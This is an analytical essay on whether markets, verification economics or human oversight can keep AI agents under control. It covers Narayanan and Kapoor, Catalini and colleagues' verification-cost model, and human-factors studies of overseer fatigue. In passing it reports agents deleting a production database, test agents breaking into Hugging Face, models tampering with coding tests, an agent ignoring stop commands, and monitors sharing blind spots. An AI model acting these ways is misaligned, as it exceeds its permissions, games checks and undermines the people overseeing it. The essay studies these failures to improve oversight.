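Their confidence in these methods rests partly on the assumptions that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI, and that superhuman speed will matter in only a few kinds of work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think narrow automated tools can handle the fast part while people control the whole system. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and it happened in the ordinary work of managing a rental company's database. Speed may therefore matter in more kinds of work than they suggest, though a circuit breaker or reversible deletion could still deal with the problem.

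### What happened to the self-driving car companies

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that safety and commercial success go together. By their account, Waymo had a strong safety culture, deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, while Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. Cruise was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had been forced to sell its unit. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but it was not yet clear how it would fare. They believe safety helped to cause these outcomes.

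This evidence is thin because it covers only three companies, leaving out Tesla. If safety had no effect on which one succeeded, the most careful one would still succeed a third of the time. Something else, such as better technology or more patient investors, might also have made Waymo both safer and more successful. Waymo tripled its weekly rides in 2025 and expanded to several new cities, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025). But Tesla launched robotaxi services in Austin and San Francisco that year, so its aggressive approach had not kept it out of the market.

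The reason Cruise fell behind is more informative than the correlation. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it largely to the loss of its licence, so a regulator, rather than customers, imposed much of the penalty. They call the role of regulation in the industry "small but helpful", which seems an understatement, because they also describe the threat of losing a licence as a constant check on companies. A firm needs no comparable licence to give an agent access to its email or database. The case is therefore good evidence that unsafe firms suffer when a regulator can stop them operating, but much weaker evidence that they would suffer without one.

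### Where markets fail

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets often fail to make firms act safely. They point to industries such as garment making, meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the consequences. Customers and workers had trouble judging how safe the products and workplaces were.

In the earlier example, if customers bear $720 of the $800 cost of an error, the firm loses only $80 and does best to deploy without controls. Each task then saves $10 but causes an average of $16 in damage. If the law makes the firm pay the full $800, buying controls becomes its most profitable choice.

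They want regulation to make firms bear the costs of poor safety, which they argue would end the race to cut corners. Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, standards and inspections govern how it operates, and labels help customers recognise a safer product.

Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is social media, where companies use a kind of AI to choose what people see. Many people blame these algorithms for social ills, but researchers still disagree about what the algorithms have caused. Competition made matters worse, because TikTok's success pushed rivals to rely more on recommendations. After a car crash, by contrast, it is relatively easy to tell whether the car failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Car safety has also had more than a century to develop, and in the early decades people did not consider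 it the manufacturer's responsibility.

They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Agents probably include uses of both kinds. The missing PocketOS database was easy to connect to one agent and one command. The harm from an agent that ranked thousands of job applicants slightly unfairly would be much harder to trace, and the firm using the agent might never lose a customer over it.

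Markets could also fail to correct unsafe AI in time if one product is very widely used or if adoption is rapid. A company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device, for example, might cause widespread data loss long before its poor safety put it out of business. If adoption is rapid, regulators could also intervene too late. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and they named the adoption rate as a key figure to watch. The economic objection that firms can profit by skipping checks that cost too much does not depend on any of these exceptions.

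### Which predictions have held

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has held up fairly well outside software. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* reports a McKinsey survey in which 62% of firms were experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% were scaling them up in any single business function. In August 2026, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited an Elsevier survey that found low use of AI for any particular clinical activity. The wider economy had not changed abruptly either. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that American economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. It adds that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without waiting for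 an organisation to adopt it.

Software is the big exception. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real-world software engineering was modest. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The change partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, because programmers can test code and restore earlier versions, which makes control easier. But coding agents can also reach live systems, where mistakes may be much harder to undo.

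Firms may also be slow to adopt AI for reasons other than a lack of control. City AM lists trust and security among the obstacles, but calls old computer systems a primary one and the lack of hard financial returns perhaps the biggest. If old systems are the main obstacle, adoption could speed up as firms replace them, even if the firms have no better control of their agents.

Meta may be one company that did hold back. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica article about Meta's abandoned plan to become "AI-native", which included cutting some teams by 60%. The article describes agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". If those actions led Meta to drop the plan, the control gap limited itself as predicted. But Meta may have dropped it simply because the agents couldn't do the jobs.

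### The revised view after the Hugging Face incident

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies would take precautions has proved less accurate. After OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face in July 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known control methods would have prevented the incident, and conceded that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". OpenAI had access to these methods and plenty of technical skill, so a lack of either cannot explain the incident.

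The incident exposed a weakness in the original argument. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still testing these agents, so it did not have to persuade any customer that they were reliable, and another company suffered the break-in. The commercial pressure that should have made OpenAI careful was therefore weak. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

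They still think the incidents support their view in one respect. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks when their behaviour came to light, and the public reacted fiercely. That gives companies a chance to correct the problem before it gets worse. The reaction also suggests that public pressure is supplying some of the control that the original essay expected from markets.

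Their position on how hard control will be has changed too. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter's 2025 guide said that controlling AI without relying on alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". By September 2026 they were calling control an unsolved problem, though they were cautiously optimistic that it could keep pace with AI's capabilities. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also call for more research, tools that put known methods into practice, and organisational changes to make sure companies use them.

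The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (October 2026) similarly blames recent incidents on oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate. It welcomes an agreement by AI executives to adopt new internal controls and independent audits. The agreement is voluntary, but the executives made it at the White House, so it is unclear how much they were responding to the market.

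In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out its position in four theses. They still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. But they call for serious institutional reform and a broad set of defences, and market forces appear in none of the theses. They also complain that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, which suggests that safety is not always enough to win over the public.

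They now consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Firms have an obvious reason to pay for backups of their own data, but much less reason to pay for the recovery of strangers their agents might harm. That recovery probably needs public money or legal liability.

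## The view that unchecked deployment pays

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that many firms will deploy AI agents they cannot control, because checking the work would cost a firm more than it stands to lose from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect firms to hold such agents back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the February working paper in which Catalini, Hui and Wu make their argument, models the economics of the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can operate with broad autonomy across many kinds of work. They assume that the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling, while the cost of verification, or checking that the result is what somebody wanted, falls much more slowly and may even rise. Under these assumptions, verification limits how much useful work people get from AI.

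Software is an early example of the problem. AI can produce thousands of lines of code in minutes, and reviewers cannot read them all. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that the code often ships anyway.

### Two costs and two thresholds

The cost to automate a task, c_A, is what a firm pays to have an agent do it. This falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify, c_H, is what it pays a person to check the result. The model sets it at

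c_H = w × feedback delay ÷ experience.

Here w is the wage, and the feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the truth about an outcome. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, but an investment in a new company may take ten years to prove good or bad. Experience shortens the effective delay, because an expert can often tell early how a piece of work will turn out.

If a task has a feedback delay of two hours and checkers cost $100 an hour, a check costs $200 when done by a newcomer whose experience counts as 1, and $50 when done by an expert whose experience counts as 4.

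A firm automates a task when c_A is below w, so that the agent is cheaper than a person. It can afford to check the task when c_H is below B, its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for the check. With a B of $60, the firm in the example would pay for the expert's check but not the newcomer's. Four quantities describe the whole economy:

- Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of tasks for which c_A is below w.
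- Human measurability, m_H, is the share for which c_H is below B.
- The verifiable share, s_v, is the share that meets both conditions.
- The measurability gap is m_A minus m_H.

The names reflect the authors' view that AI can take over any task whose results people can measure, however much education it used to require. The measurability gap counts kinds of task rather than actions per hour, so it differs from a backlog of reviews. A firm can have such a backlog even if it could easily afford to hire enough people to clear it.

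### A worked example with ten tasks

In a hypothetical economy with ten equally important tasks, agents can do seven of them more cheaply than people can, people can afford to check five, and four meet both conditions.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper to automate | 4 | 3 |
| Cheaper to leave to people | 1 | 2 |

So m_A is 0.7, m_H is 0.5, s_v is 0.4 and the measurability gap is 0.2. But three tasks in ten are cheap to automate and too costly to check. The gap comes out too small because it subtracts all five checkable tasks, including one that people still do. Being able to check that task does nothing to control the agents.

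Suppose a monitoring tool makes two of the three exposed tasks affordable to check. This raises m_H to 0.7 and brings the gap to zero, but agents can still do one task in ten that nobody can afford to check. A government that tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that checking had caught up with what agents can do.

The exposed share always equals the gap plus the share of tasks that people have the resources to check but do not automate. The gap can therefore be smaller than the exposed share, but never larger.

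Catalini and colleagues recognise this, noting that the gap can even be negative and that the risk comes from the exposed tasks. But they still use the gap in their equation for alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend, where alignment declines when the gap is positive and recovers when people spend time on checking. If the gap is zero and people do any checking at all, alignment eventually becomes perfect. Agents in the ten-task economy would therefore become perfectly aligned even though one task in ten went unchecked.

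The two measures are equal if agents can do every task more cheaply than people, which is the long-run case the authors care most about. Until then, the exposed share is the better measure.

### Why firms would deploy agents they cannot check

A cautious firm could leave the exposed tasks to people. In the model it uses agents instead, because it keeps all the savings and bears only part of the cost of mistakes. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse", because the faulty work looks like good work when it arrives. They measure it as

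X_A = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share of deployed work) × amount of agent labour.

If the ten-task economy automates all seven tasks, three-sevenths (43%) of the agents' work goes unchecked. If alignment is 0.9, about 4% of all agent work is both unchecked and misdirected.

The paper's examples include code that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, and a tutoring program that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. In both cases, a firm could collect revenue long before anyone discovered the harm. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that firms can learn an agent's failure rate by trying it on less important work, because a trial would reveal failures that appear within days but miss those that take years.

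The firm in the previous example has less reason to adopt controls because it bears only $80 of an $800 error. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking also helps other firms by producing better tools and a record of what goes wrong. Suppose another hour of checking would prevent $100 of harm across the economy, including $20 to the firm itself. The firm will stop once the next hour costs more than $20, although the economy would gain from any hour that costs less than $100. If every firm does the same, the tools and records that make checking cheaper for all of them will develop more slowly.

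Not all of the past failures that the paper cites as precursors fit. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading drained the US share market of buyers within minutes, which hurt many people who had no part in designing the algorithms. In 2021 the property company Zillow bought houses using a pricing model that overvalued them. Zillow itself bore that risk, so the case looks more like a firm misjudging its own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such losses to teach firms caution. The Hugging Face break-in is a better example of an externality.

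### How the supply of checkers could shrink

The cost of checking could also rise because fewer people know how to do it. In many jobs, people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it. If agents take over those parts, firms save money now but train fewer of the experts they will need later. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop and write it as

yearly change in experience = time on routine work + time on simulated practice − decay rate × experience.

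Suppose people in a profession spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year through forgetting and retirement. Experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. If agents then cut routine work to a fifth of people's time, experience falls towards 2. After about seven years it is halfway there, and checking costs 43% more at the same wage. Eventually checking costs two and a half times as much. The firm gets its savings at once, so it may give little weight to the later shortage of experience.

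Some evidence supports the start of this process. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The declines were concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted them. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in California, puts the 16% figure beneath a chain of events that starts with automated entry-level work and ends with nobody left to check the machines. The figure supports only the first part of that chain because it measures employment. It will take years to find out whether the remaining juniors become worse at checking.

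Existing experts may also help to replace themselves. When an expert corrects an agent's draft, the correction can become training data for the next agent. The authors call this the codifier's curse. Refusing to take part achieves little, because another expert with similar knowledge will accept the pay. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says he expects the same in legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage.

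However, the curse does not necessarily widen the gap. Corrections teach software what to reject as well as what to produce, so the paper recommends that firms keep records of rejected drafts and near misses. The same hour of expert work could therefore raise both m_A and m_H. The paper's core equations leave out this feedback from checking to automation, so the model does not show which effect would be larger.

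Pay is another complication, because in one extension of the model wages rise faster than experience, which makes experts more expensive per check than novices. Taken literally, this means that losing experience would make checking cheaper, the opposite of what the missing junior loop predicts. The core model avoids the contradiction by holding wages fixed. Experts' pay would probably rise as they became scarcer, but neither version models this.

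### Where demand for monitoring comes from

In the model, monitoring tools lower c_H. With a good trace of an agent's actions, a checker can find a mistake before its consequences appear, which shortens the feedback delay. If a tool halves the delay in the earlier example, the cost of a check falls from $200 to $100 for the newcomer and from $50 to $25 for the expert. The firm's $60 budget still does not cover the newcomer. If a new liability rule raises the budget to $120, the firm can also afford the newcomer, but only with the tool.

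The budget depends on what failures cost the firm. Catalini and colleagues assume that a firm chooses the level of checking that minimises its checking costs plus its losses from unchecked failures. The benefit to the firm of making a bit more work verifiable is then proportional to

cost to the firm of each failure × (1 − alignment) × amount of agent labour.

In the model, a firm that doubles its agents doubles the benefit of better checking. This is the closest the model comes to Beniger's mechanism, in which growth itself creates a need for control. But if failures cost the firm nothing, better checking has no benefit, no matter how many agents the firm runs. So an economy could have a very large control gap and almost no demand for monitoring.

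Lawsuits, insurance premiums and reputational damage all increase the cost of failure to the firm. Incidents can also increase it by frightening customers and giving insurers data for setting prices. The market for insurance against AI failures has at least begun. In February 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent after a certification process that tested the agent in simulated attacks.

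The formula also implies that firms with better-behaved agents will buy less monitoring. This is sensible if a firm is right about its agents, but a firm that wrongly believes its agents behave well will also cut back on the checks that could have revealed the problem.

Monitoring may also lead to more deployment. The paper recommends that a firm set a limit on its unchecked, misdirected work and run only as many agents as the limit allows. In the ten-task example, the monitoring tool cuts the unchecked share of deployed work from three-sevenths to one-seventh. With alignment unchanged, the firm can then triple its agents and stay within the same limit, so it gets more work done but leaves as much unchecked as before.

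### When AI checks AI

A firm can also replace the human checker with another AI model. A check then costs whichever is less, the person or the model, and the model's cost falls as computing gets cheaper. This could bring c_H below B for almost every task. Catalini and colleagues warn that the drop would often be an illusion, because models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the checker may approve the agent's errors. The firm will then record more verified work even as the results get worse.

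Shared blind spots matter most when a firm relies on several layers of checks. Suppose two automated checkers each miss 10% of an agent's mistakes. If their misses are independent, 10 mistakes in 1,000 get past both. If the second checker misses 80% of whatever the first misses, 80 get past both. One checker alone would have missed 100, so the firm has paid for a second checker that catches only 20 more.

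There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Models tended to score less accurate models too highly, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

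*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and have no consistent bias, averaging their forecasts cuts the average squared error by about 15% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2.

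Recent work on automated grading supports both parts of the warning, that AI checks are cheap and that they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts and writes no explanation. Jev gave about 5,000 verdicts on material such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies for a total of about six cents. A person who spent a minute on each would need 83 hours. But Jev's verdicts matched the human ones only 13% of the time on learners' essays, against 81% on chemistry answers. When conventional language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage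 points over the best single judge.

These studies do not show how often an automated monitor would miss a harmful action by an agent. Deleting a database may be easier to recognise as a mistake than misjudging an essay. Human graders also disagree with one another, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that errors in the human labels could make the judges' mistakes look more alike than they are.

Common blind spots do not necessarily mean that AI checking makes things worse. The model assumes this harm by multiplying the rate at which alignment declines by a large penalty whenever AI does the checking. But the three exposed tasks in the example would otherwise go unchecked, so a monitor that catches half the mistakes is an improvement unless the firm responds by deploying more agents or dropping other safeguards.

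The paper itself mentions a case in which AI checking helped. While training on coding tasks, some models learned to tamper with the automated tests instead of fixing the code. The tests failed to catch this, but researchers found out because another model was monitoring their written reasoning.

### The authors' remedies

Catalini and colleagues conclude, in Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 447*, that people need to put their abilities into monitoring and verifying what machines do. They propose three ways to make that possible or to limit the damage when it is not. Observability tools would condense an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can follow. Simulated practice would give juniors the experience they no longer get from routine work, as flight simulators do for pilots. Finally, agents would fall back to cautious behaviour when nobody could check them, which would help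 even if the gap remained.

Catalini and his co-authors recommend using AI checkers with different origins from the agents and testing them against independently established facts. Kim and colleagues found shared errors across companies, so different origins may help less than they hope. They also favour cryptographic records that prove which model and data produced a result, though somebody still has to find out whether the result is right. Catalini, who founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, has worked on such technology for years.

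The paper recommends that governments require liability insurance for agents above a certain level of autonomy, standardise incident reports and fund public records of failures. Wu's slides similarly recommend public funding of verification, liability for unchecked output, and apprenticeships in checking.

In the Farsight interview, Catalini emphasizes four priorities, which are retraining, open-source models, public data on outcomes and failures, and better conditions for new companies. Catalini argues that governments would accomplish more by making verification easier to build and sell than through "any safety mandate written in advance". But Catalini also calls for rules that make firms pay for the risks they create. Judging by the model, such rules are essential where firms would otherwise lose nothing from failures.

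### How well the argument holds up

Catalini and colleagues have not fitted their model to data, and they give no estimates for how fast experience decays, how quickly alignment declines or how large the penalty for AI checking should be. They also count every task equally, though an unchecked change to a payment system may matter more than a thousand unchecked meeting summaries. The model helps work out what would follow from a high cost of checking, but it cannot show that the cost will stay high.

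Some of the evidence for a widening gap concerns only the cost of doing the work. Murray reports the paper's example of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems on which AI's accuracy rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. The benchmark marks each solution by running tests, so it consists of tasks that a computer can check easily. Rapid progress on it is therefore weak evidence that checking has fallen behind.

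MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". This overstates the paper's model, in which tools and practice can both reduce that time. It is also too strong for checking in general, since people can confirm a mathematical proof without repeating the search that found it, and software can check a proof written in a suitable form. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work is much easier to check than to produce.

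Their formula probably overstates the cost of checking when feedback is slow. Read literally, it puts the cost of checking an investment that takes ten years to pay off at ten years of a novice's wages. They justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible the whole time. But an insurer can carry thousands of long risks at once, and one person can be responsible for many decisions while working on new ones.

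There is also a problem of definition. Once a check becomes fully measurable, as when a program runs a set of tests, the authors count it as part of doing the work. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet measure, which makes it partly true by definition that people remain the bottleneck. How much of the work falls into that remainder is an empirical question, and several findings would suggest that it is small or that firms handle it well:

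- The full cost of checking agents' work falls as fast as the cost of producing it, and independent audits find no rise in missed errors.
- Firms consistently keep agents away from tasks they cannot check, even where the law would not make them pay for mistakes.
- Firms that bear little of the cost of failures spend about as much on checking as otherwise similar firms that bear most of it.
- People who start their careers working with AI become as good at spotting its mistakes as those who learned by doing the routine work themselves.

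A few years without visible failures would be weak evidence for or against the theory, because it predicts that unchecked work will look fine until its hidden faults emerge. A better test would be to pay experts to thoroughly examine a random sample of the agent work that firms accepted without review, and to repeat this each year to see whether the error rate changes.

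## The view that people oversee agents badly however much they can see

Catalini and colleagues assume that good monitoring tools make human checks cheaper, so firms buy more checks. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt the value of those checks. They argue that supervising an automated system wears down the attention and skill the supervisor needs. Even a person with a perfect view of an agent may then miss its mistakes, or notice one and not know how to correct it. If this is right, firms could pay for excellent monitoring and still not regain control.

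### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers often automated a process because they thought its operators were unreliable, but left the operators any tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

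Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

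Bainbridge wrote, citing vigilance studies, that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log is not much help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, because the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

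Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators, and that later generations would lack their skills. The missing junior loop is much the same prediction applied to AI.

A clearer display might even make this worse. Bainbridge speculated that operators with very clear displays might learn less about the plant, because people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. The same could apply to tools that condense an agent's work into a few signals.

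### Automation complacency

People tend to check an automated system less carefully once it has worked steadily for a while, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse than the others at catching the routine's failures.

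When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could monitor well, at least for half an hour, but did it badly while doing something else. Yet people often use agents so that they can do something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried a web-browsing agent, and eight wanted to leave it running while they did other tasks.

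*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow an automated aid's advice when it is wrong or miss problems that the aid misses.

### How agents could wear down their overseers

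In their August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent is trying to get their own work done while supervising it. They have to follow plans, tool uses and reasoning that appear faster than they can read, and the agent's account of its actions may be wrong. Repeated approval prompts lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need, as Bainbridge warned.

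The evidence for long-term harm is still early. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. They call for more research on how people's abilities change in different workplaces.

They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. A tired overseer might approve a vague plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later overseers then find it easier to approve without thinking, which produces more misleading approvals to train on. This can happen without the developer intending it. In a worse version, an agent learns which failures people rarely look for and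 limits its bad behaviour to those.

This loop is a hypothesis, and its strength depends on how much developers train on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI models. This shift would probably weaken the loop, but it would also give people less chance to correct the agents.

### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight.

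| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits set in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Agents did not always follow instructions, and developers knew little about how they worked |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Developers could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
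| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at logs or noticed an unusually long run | The agent's stated reasons could be confidently wrong, and correcting it midway often failed |
| Later review | Read the changed code and ran tests | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. If so, waiting for the result was reasonable. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people supervise agents on long tasks.

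When reviewing finished work, developers took four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects still seems the most worrying, because that is where developers are least able to judge its work.

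An October 2026 experiment gives some idea of how many mistakes get through, which interviews cannot show. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that passed the supplied checks, although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

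In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often it was the wrong thing. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants found evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant. They could see all the code, so more visibility would not have solved the problem.

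Programming skill helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's claim that supervisors need practice at the work itself.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive because only six people were in the second situation.

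After participants saw their results from the first round, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. This lends some support to an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan as an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Developers in ordinary work also seldom get a list of the faults they missed.

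Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps. Twelve people judged whether a web agent's answers were correct, using either an ordinary trace or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the trace. They also rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the trace. Green ticks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly assessed as met may have misled them. The experiment is too small to rule out a useful improvement, and participants could look up answers themselves, which may have narrowed the difference.

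### Who takes the blame

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, that such promises make users responsible without giving them the means to oversee the agent. To intervene usefully, people must know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over what it may do. Companies tend to offer approval prompts instead, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The user then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that other people's choices made likely.

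Summer Yue's inbox agent neither waited for permission nor stopped when told. Blaming users for agents' failures may reduce the demand for monitoring. If a company can point to the person who clicked "approve", it may lose less from those failures and so have less reason to make its agents easier to oversee.

Samir Passi is also an author of the position paper and the developer study, so the three works are not independent. The new evidence in *The Oversight Fallacy* comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its figures fell within the allowed margin, but the team reviewed its steps and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close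 to the average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Finding such errors can take a lot of reading. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take 36 minutes to read at 200 words a minute.

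Passi and Singh therefore want "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, a few cues that show an expert when to step in. Ryo's cue, for a task about how flies walk, was a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the lines did not, something had gone wrong. But the plot could not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

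### Supervision by exception

One reply to the critics is that people don't need to watch everything. An agent could work alone within set limits and call for a person only when a rule requires it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource and makes these rules central to the design. Some evidence suggests that selective supervision works better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which referring selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%.

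Some products already work partly this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can then change its details rather than only allow or refuse it.

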